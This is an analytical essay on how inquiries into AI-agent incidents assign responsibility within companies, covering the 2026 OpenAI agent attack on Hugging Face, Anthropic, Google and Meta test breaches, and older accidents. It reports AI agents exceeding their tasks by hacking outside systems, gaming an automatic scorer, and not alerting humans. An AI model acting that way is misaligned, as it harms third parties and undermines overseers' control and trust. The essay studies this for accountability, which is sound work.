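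METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but carried on. A search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions.

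METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May but included the advice of 27 June, the incident of 5 July and the restart. None of the questions was about the staff who made those decisions. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies.

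The report therefore holds no level of management responsible, and never claimed that it would. Its mandate resembles that of the Turgeman committee, which could comment at length on the Israeli army but not on the cabinet. Unlike that committee, these investigators were outsiders and published their terms, so readers can see the limits of the inquiry. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the text says so.

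Even METR's preferred method would have revealed little about managers. After the attack, METR called on companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder. The August investigation did not examine the role of training. Doing so would bring an inquiry closer to human decisions, because people choose what to reward, but investigators would still have to ask who had made those choices.

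METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. John Allspaw made a similar argument for protecting engineers who admit mistakes. Here, though, such restraint might benefit a whole company, which has lawyers and a press office and can decide whether to let investigators in.

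The researchers had only six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out. This weakens the findings about agents' intentions more than the counts of how many agents took part, though AI analysis contributed to the counts too.

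### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

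The complaint places responsibility higher in OpenAI's hierarchy than either August report does. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and speed before safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Executives and directors are mainly responsible for a company's culture and public promises.

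But the complaint names no executive or director. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties whom the state may identify later. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta said at a press conference that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility, but that the party he repeatedly identified was "OpenAI". Dennis Thompson's objection to holding only an organisation responsible applies here, because a verdict against the company would not distinguish the person who approved the restart from any colleague who argued against it.

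Bonta was responding to a description of the incident that emphasised the machines' role. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed." No human directed the attack, but people had set up the conditions that made it possible and restored them on 7 July.

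#### Allegations and findings

The complaint matches OpenAI's own account on three points: agents escaped, warning signs came first, and the company did not stop the tests in time. OpenAI's admissions are good evidence here, since it had no obvious motive to invent them.

The California Attorney General goes beyond them in writing that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. These two failures probably occurred at different levels. An on-call responder who did not understand an alert would have missed it, while a manager who understood it and kept the experiment going would have ignored it. OpenAI's report contains some evidence that the incident leaders, at least, missed signs, but it does not settle whether anyone ignored them. A pleading can leave both possibilities open, but an inquiry into responsibility would have to decide which applied to each person.

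The complaint also states that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. OpenAI says instead that Hugging Face's public announcement came first, but that its own alert of 19 July led its staff to make the connection, and that it then told Hugging Face. Both versions reflect poorly on the monitoring, since the attack had ended six days before the alert.

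OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and reports that by the state's count OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public. If the total is right, it strengthens the case against management, because a long series of escapes is difficult to blame on one responder's advice. But the total does not show how many incidents came before July or how many of those managers knew about, and both would matter a great deal.

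Other officials have been less careful. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand by 15 states and describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI's report describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. The mistake affects who seems responsible, because executives usually decide on a release, while researchers can often start an internal test themselves.

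#### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri objected that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office. But in its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

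He also pointed to the independent report, which OpenAI had "commissioned and published", as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* paraphrased it. But METR published the report itself and took no payment for it. More importantly, the report does not address the state's main accusation, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the safeguards out.

METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, which gives some support to the claim that every major developer has the same problem. As a defence, this claim is similar to the one that helped the managers of the Herald in court, and it has the weakness that the substitution test has when applied to senior people. If a whole industry accepts escapes from test environments as normal, judging each company against the others will excuse all of them.

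Some critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Four days before California sued, campaigning organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

California's claim that the attack was entirely foreseeable may reflect hindsight bias. BP's leaders at Texas City were judged only by what people knew before the disaster. OpenAI's logs show that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, which now looks like an obvious warning. But investigators may have found those entries only after the attack, and OpenAI's report does not show that anyone noticed them at the time.

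Staff knew by 27 June that agents taking ExploitGym were communicating and moving through the network, and by 5 July that someone had taken over the package service. They could have foreseen another escape from this, but not that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face. METR's findings make the attack look even less predictable. The agents believed that the scorer would check their records for cheating, and they spent much of their effort getting around this check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out on the first night.

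The decision to restart on 7 July is therefore the one that most needs explaining. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about and removed the shared login, and on 6 July the rebuilt service had blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. A manager who knew only this could reasonably have thought the problem was solved. In that case, much of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the incident process, because it failed to get the 27 June finding to the leaders handling the next incident. A manager who knew about the message board and restarted anyway would personally bear much more of the responsibility.

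## What do other AI developers' inquiries say about their managers?

Published explanations of other serious failures at AI developers differ in how far up the company they reach. The two that reach highest are also the oldest. Both are inquiries by outsiders into failures involving driverless cars.

### Uber and Cruise

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

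The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture. They also include the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

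Uber's managers had removed some of the defences that might have made up for Vasquez's inattention. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one, and that its driverless-car unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. Ranking the operator first is defensible, since watching the road was her job, but people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and a company that leaves one person to do it alone should expect this.

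The board aimed one of its recommendations well above the operator. According to a letter from NHTSA (2020), the federal road-safety regulator, the board recommended that the agency require anyone testing such systems to submit a safety self-assessment.

Only the person at the bottom of the hierarchy faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had left the business. It had agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles.

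Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, got into trouble mainly for what it told people after an accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The next day Cruise staff met regulators and other officials and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging. According to extracts that Luu published from the later inquiry, in three meetings internet problems spoiled the playback and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

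General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. After three months the firm concluded that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intentionally deceived regulators, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's reasons for the failure: poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality with regulators, and a "fundamental misapprehension" of the company's duty to be open with government and the public.

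The firm's phrase "poor leadership" is as vague as the US Navy's finding that its leaders had accepted more risk, but the firm was more specific elsewhere. It wrote that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting media reports that their car had caused the accident. It also described several occasions when the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, decided to withhold information, according to Jobs & Hire (2024).

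Vogt had resigned in November 2023, two months before Cruise published the report. CBT News reports that the company's co-founders and nine other leaders left, while Carscoops reports that nine senior figures left, including Vogt. Cruise also laid off 24 per cent of its workforce. The company accepted the law firm's conclusions, which was easier to do because the managers concerned had already left.

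The law firm had examined whether Cruise misled anyone, not who had judged the cars ready to drive around San Francisco without a human. It may also have been too lenient in finding that nobody at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. In November 2024 federal prosecutors announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation of the crash, and had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme.

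### Two chatbot companies explain themselves

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's short first explanation thin, but he compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

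OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked useful on its own. One was a new reward signal, a score that training uses to favour some answers over others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The automated tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody had added a test for it to the launch process. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by hand, did say that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

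OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had passed its tests. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call." OpenAI thus blamed the launch decision, which senior management normally makes, rather than the testers' work or the training data. But it refers to the decision-maker only as "we", so readers can't tell whether that person heard the testers' doubts directly or in a summary, or whether anyone argued for a delay.

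The admission may also partly reflect outcome bias. Expert testers may well have had vague doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine. If so, launching despite such doubts was normal practice and usually harmless. OpenAI gives no figures on this.

OpenAI's main remedy fits the fault fairly well. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence for them is only qualitative and the user trials look good. This changes the criteria for the decision that went wrong, but OpenAI did not say who would apply them. The testers' warning was mild, like the ferry captain's letter "for good order", and a manager keen to launch can still find such a warning too slight to act on. A stronger remedy would have included decision rights, meaning explicit rules on who may stop, approve or restart an activity, so that a particular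 tester could delay a launch. OpenAI did not promise to clarify such rights until August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the fault much lower down. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI explained that there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers, and that whoever made the change had got around the usual review. This places the fault with an unnamed person and clears the managers above by definition, because a change that a manager had approved would not be unauthorised. It does not explain why one person could rewrite the instructions of a public product without anyone else's consent. The remedies did address that weakness. xAI said it would publish the prompts, prevent employees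 from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot that had made it prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The code included outdated instructions not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI removed the code and reorganised the surrounding system.

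This time xAI did not call the change unauthorised, so a rule against unauthorised edits may not have prevented it. Either somebody with authority had approved those instructions or nobody had checked what the update would bring back into use. Preventing both is the responsibility of managers, but xAI's explanation did not mention managers.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published three accounts of one group of incidents between July and September 2026 and located the fault differently each time.

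After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude had internet access, contrary to the prompt, and broke into three real organisations. One model reached a database of real records. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

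Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", the security start-up Irregular. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which it called "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture".

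By saying "as if", Anthropic takes on the repairs without stating how much of the fault was its own. The two organisations misunderstood each other, and somebody at Anthropic was presumably supposed to confirm that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic conceded that both sides could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs during the tests, but it did not say whose job this was. It left out blame, as John Allspaw recommended, but published none of the detailed staff accounts that his method depends on.

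On 31 August Anthropic diagnosed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers how people worked in more detail than the July report, mostly in a passage about training. By spring 2026 the company was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents.

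The reviewers' mistakes were active failures, but the pace of production was a latent condition, and managers had more control over it than reviewers did. In April, before any of this became public, Anthropic tried to deal with the pace by freezing changes to its training tasks for about a month. It also flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for repair. Its newer remedy, stricter criteria for dismissing a flag, is aimed at the reviewers, and would add to their work if they were dismissing flags because they had too many to check. Anthropic does not say whether it now limits production to what reviewers can handle.

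The lack of monitoring also resulted from a choice of priorities. In April the security team had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic writes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. For most evaluations, the company had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. It does not say who decided that this was enough.

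The remedies for testing closely match the operational failure. Outside testers must now verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model in real time. They should also tell the model what it may not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of making a claim about its surroundings that might be false. Anthropic paused some testing and training while it made changes. That is a decision for senior managers, although Anthropic's diagnosis leaves them out.

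In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Researchers had rerun the booby-trapped-package incident from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the behaviour as misaligned, but maintained that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

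The main emphasis moved from a misunderstanding with a contractor to weak operations, and then to the model. Experiments support the last change well, and it made Anthropic's product look worse, so there is little reason to think it was self-serving. But the model is not a level of authority, and a better account of Claude's reasoning does not explain why nobody was watching runs that each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

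In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, who was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and when staff had to escalate an incident to the company's leaders. He called Anthropic's reply to his earlier questions insufficient.

An outside inquiry might supply some answers. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks and to let its employees share confidential information. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is separate from this inquiry and concerns the use of AI in the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

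### One contractor and four developers

Irregular had also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and models from all three had broken into outside systems during its tests. OpenAI's case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular says the breaches at the four developers were a single issue and that it told the companies concerned in late July. The public learned of the breaches one company at a time over seven weeks. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the breaches are better understood as a failure to manage a supplier than as four models escaping control.

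Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, placed the fault entirely outside the company, blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", as quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Meta found out about the breach only when Irregular told it. Stone promised a full retrospective but announced no change to how Meta chooses or checks its testers. Even if Irregular alone misconfigured the environment, somebody at Meta had arranged for it to test a model with hacking skills, and Meta evidently had no way of noticing the breach itself.

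Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google had thought the breaches did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president for security engineering, stressed that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped". By then, the model had already guessed one company's password and used login details belonging to others.

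Adkins said the events showed the importance of training models to act responsibly, which is Google's job. But the only procedural change she described, in remarks quoted in Radio Generation's *Gemini AI breaches three companies during Google security trial*, was one that the contractor, Irregular, had "now made to their testing processes". Google also decided to say nothing publicly for seven weeks. Senior managers probably made that decision, and changes at Irregular would not affect it.

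Irregular attributed its part in the incidents to front-line staff. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real web address, "due to human oversight". Irregular plans to check such names continuously, agree each test's set-up more clearly with customers, and review more of the models' actions by hand.

Irregular also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations. This deadline leaves little time to check a complicated environment, and managers at Irregular and perhaps at its customers must have agreed to it. The company promises new protocols "while meeting the constraints of the testing process", which suggests that the deadline will remain. The ferry company's managers had similarly put the Herald's officers under time pressure.

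The number of scenarios is also evidence of which level is at fault. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic's July report describes three incidents, each with a different scenario. A badly chosen name in one scenario could be one engineer's mistake. If several scenarios had an open connection that nobody knew about, the fault is more likely in how the two companies set up and checked their tests, which is the managers' responsibility.

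Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the news site The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also objected, according to the site's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that Irregular had given no dates, no criteria for checking its improvements and no named owners for them. Without named owners, outsiders cannot tell which level of the company has to carry out the improvements.

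### How high each inquiry reached

The levels in the table are an interpretation, because most of the companies did not assign the fault to a level themselves.

| Case | Who investigated | Highest level at fault | What the main remedy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | NTSB | Regulator | Federal oversight and the company's safety management |
| Cruise, 2023 | Law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors | Senior management, including the chief executive | Dealings with regulators, after the leaders had left |
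| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI | Probably senior management, identified only as "we" | Criteria for launching a model |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | Front line: an unnamed person | Review of changes to the prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | None: a code update | The code |
| Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | Front-line reviewers; no level given for the operational failure | Test environments, monitoring and training |
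| Muse Spark, 2026 | Meta | Outside contractor | Nothing announced |
| Gemini, 2026 | Google | Outside contractor, by implication | The contractor's procedures |

Outside investigators criticised more senior people than companies did when investigating themselves. We would expect this if independence matters, but eight rows are weak evidence for it. A woman died in Tempe and another was badly hurt in San Francisco, and regulators were already involved in both cases, so the seriousness of the harm may explain the difference equally well. The law firm was also not fully independent, because the company it was investigating paid for the work.

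Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's failings take up more room here than Meta's partly because Anthropic released three long accounts and Meta released a statement. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to answer when asked in early August whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later said that by then it had already told every developer concerned. Some of these companies may also have reviewed their managers' decisions privately, as BP did after Texas City.

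## Why is responsibility harder to place inside an AI company?

AI developers may protect managers by leaving them out of post-mortems, but even an honest investigator would struggle to work out who was responsible. Commercial pressure affects almost every decision at these companies, and investigators can rarely tie it to a particular one. Different teams often know different parts of what went wrong, and some influential people have no formal authority over the work. The AI model is also an obvious thing to blame.

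### When does commercial pressure cause a decision?

AI developers are under pressure to release products even when nothing goes wrong, so pressure alone explains little about a failure. To show that pressure caused a decision, an investigator needs evidence that people would have decided differently with more time or money.

A schedule is evidence if someone shortened a test to meet it, and a budget is evidence if a cut removed a check that would have caught the fault. A refused request is usually stronger evidence, especially if cost was the stated reason, because it shows that someone saw the need and someone else decided not to meet it. An overruled objection is harder to interpret. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, it may have trusted its automated tests more.

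Few of the AI cases have evidence this specific. Irregular works to tight deadlines, but nobody has shown that its engineers skipped a check for lack of time. The evidence is better for Anthropic, which produced training tasks faster than it checked them, although the company only suspects that faulty tasks contributed to Claude's break-ins.

#### What NASA's records showed

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. All seven people on board were killed. The evening before, engineers at the contractor that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather. A presidential commission's report suggested that NASA managers, anxious to keep to the schedule, had knowingly broken safety rules and ignored the engineers.

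Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct. More than a year into her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, and commission members took this to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review. An outsider reading an AI company's internal messages could easily misread its terms in the same way.

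Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger disaster to the normalisation of deviance. After a flight damaged the O-ring seals, engineers first treated the damage as a danger sign, then analysed it and concluded that the seals could tolerate it. When the next flight succeeded, that conclusion became a precedent. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments.

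Schedule and cost still mattered, though less visibly than the commission thought. Vaughan (1998) argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that they shaped people's judgement before anyone consciously weighed costs and benefits. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the O-rings. If the parachutes failed, NASA lost expensive boosters at sea, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". On the night before the launch, the contractor's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before costly preparations began at midnight. They divided up the charts and sent them without checking them together, and NASA managers found errors that undermined the case for delay. An inquiry that looked only for an overruled objection would have missed how time pressure had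 already weakened the engineers' case.

But if pressure works without anyone noticing, an investigator can claim to see it in any decision. The parachute testimony is persuasive because it covers two problems in the same job and shows that the expensive one got the attention. Investigators could make similar comparisons at AI companies. At OpenAI, responders opened an incident when agents overwhelmed a shared service, but the incident leaders had not heard of the agents' message board, which had not disrupted anyone's work. This fits the idea that staff attended to whatever held up their work, but it is only one pair of events, and responders may have noticed the outage simply because outages are hard to miss.

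#### Does the explanation excuse everyone?

Vaughan places much of the responsibility above the managers who approved the launch. NASA's leaders had won funding by promising routine, economical space flight, and Congress and the White House had accepted the bargain. After the loss of a second shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) likewise called on the White House and Congress to recognise the role of their decisions and take responsibility for safety.

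In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson objects that Vaughan's thesis reduces the Challenger launch decision to business as usual by administrators following bureaucratic habit. The objection has some force, because people at NASA and its contractor could have acted differently. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all the launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the same data but never plotted it that way.

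Vaughan writes that punishment is appropriate and that people must answer for the harm they cause. But she argues that punishment isn't enough, because their replacements will face the same pressures and probably make similar decisions.

### How well does the Challenger comparison fit?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same drift. Drawing on Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it identifies four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from understanding what others are doing, even when nobody is hiding anything.

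Structural secrecy fits the OpenAI case well, because news of the message board did not reach the incident leaders. Production pressure at NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe. The OpenAI case is similar in one respect, in that a test run continued after an alert because on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

False assurance is harder to establish because it requires that managers knew about earlier escapes and took the lack of harm as a sign of safety. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, but not that particular managers drew this conclusion. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack under this heading, although the agents' actions don't show what managers had come to accept.

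The fourth mechanism, the erosion of outside checks, fits AI companies least well. Outside checks on Boeing had eroded because its own employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic". AI companies have barely any outside checks to erode, though that absence may be just as dangerous.

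The cases also differ in how people came to accept the risk. NASA's staff came to accept it in formal reviews over nearly a decade. Following every rule reassured them that their conclusions were sound. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first attempt to get online and the attack, and the company has since promised to clarify who may stop an activity. Barkett and colleagues warn that adding rules is unlikely to be enough when drift happens through rule-following. This is good advice for an organisation like NASA, but a company where staff are unsure who can stop a test probably needs more rules.

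Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove little. They selected three disasters, so they cannot say how often similar organisations drift without a disaster. Their evidence from inside AI companies comes largely from safety researchers who left, some of whom describe standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. These accounts are first-hand, but people who resign over safety are not representative of staff. Barkett and colleagues concede that the same evidence is consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof".

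They suggest a test in which a company that is learning would revise its safety policies when it gets new information about risks, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen them in response to competitors. The test is sensible but may be hard to apply, because releases and incidents come so close together that a single revision could follow both. Drafts and internal comments would be better evidence of why a policy changed than the date of the change.

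### When each team knows only part of the story

At NASA, distributing information more widely did not solve the problem. Before each flight, engineers presented their risk assessments to a series of review panels. According to Vaughan, the lowest-level reviews involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, while the top review involved two pages and ten minutes. Senior officials knew that the O-rings were suffering damage, but the contradictory data no longer reached them. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a fault only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious.

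Inside an AI company, researchers know what they trained a model to do, security staff see the network traffic, and alignment specialists study why models misbehave. A security responder sees a message board between agents mainly as misuse of a server, while an alignment specialist might see it as a sign that the agents have begun to cooperate. Neither can judge the danger alone, which makes the problem of many hands especially awkward, because each person may act reasonably on what they know.

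Contractors divide the knowledge further. In the shuttle years, NASA relied increasingly on outside firms, and many of its engineers moved from working on the hardware to overseeing contractors. The teleconference before the Challenger launch connected 34 people at three sites by voice only. During the call, the contractor's team left the line, and its managers reversed their engineers' advice. When the team returned, people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected to launching, and the engineers did not know that some of those people expected NASA to call off the launch. Anthropic and Irregular had a comparable misunderstanding over a test that was supposed to be closed but had a live internet connection.

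People can still be responsible when knowledge is divided. Someone divided the work, decided which findings one team had to pass to another, and chose what a contractor had to confirm in writing. An investigator can examine these management decisions even if no individual saw the whole danger. Decisions at an AI company may also be easier to reconstruct than those at a ferry line of the 1980s, because so much of the company's work leaves dated logs and messages. Vaughan could trace NASA's decisions because the presidential commission had compelled the agency to hand over its records, including more than 122,000 pages of documents.

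### Authority outside the organisation chart

In a young company, a founder or an admired researcher may settle a question with a short message, and a manager may formally approve the decision afterwards. An investigator who relies on job titles will then hold the manager responsible. This is plausible, but none of the findings from AI developers described so far documents such a case. Kyle Vogt decided to withhold information at Cruise, but as chief executive he had the formal authority to do so. The nearest example is the unnamed person at xAI who rewrote Grok's instructions without the usual review. That case shows that access to a system can matter more than permission to change it, but it isn't evidence about the influence of reputation.

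Evidence from NASA suggests that unwritten rules affected who spoke. Vaughan found that several people on the pre-launch teleconference had information that might have changed the outcome but kept quiet, some out of deference to authority and others because they had not worked on the boosters recently. The only participant who feared a catastrophe also said nothing. One engineer later told government investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". An organisation chart would show these people as part of the discussion, although in practice they had no say.

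An informal company could handle warnings better than NASA did if a junior researcher can write directly to the chief executive. That would also make responsibility easier to place, because the message would show what the chief executive knew. An investigator should ask who signed the decision, whose opinion people waited for, and who could have reversed it. The last two questions would help explain OpenAI's restart of testing on 7 July 2026.

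### Blaming the model or the nearest person

Investigators of an AI incident can stop at the model's behaviour, much as investigators of older accidents stopped at the operator. A model that cheats and breaks into other companies' systems is a familiar kind of culprit, and developers know to respond by training it differently. Blaming the model is also easier than blaming a person, because a model has no career to lose and cannot dispute the findings.

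In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Elish compares the human operator nearest an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. Ice crystals formed on the aircraft's speed sensors in a storm, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control.

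The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez after the fatal Uber crash partly fits the idea, because she alone faced charges even though managers had removed other safeguards. But she had also been looking away from the road, so she may have deserved some of the blame even if she took more than her share.

If an inquiry into an AI developer blames the model, it overlooks the managers who chose the model's training and test environment. If it reacts by looking for a human to blame, it may settle on whoever was on call, because that person's decision is the easiest to find. Investigators still need to study the model closely, because interviews with managers would not have revealed what OpenAI's training had rewarded.

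### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to organise the technical part of such an inquiry. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

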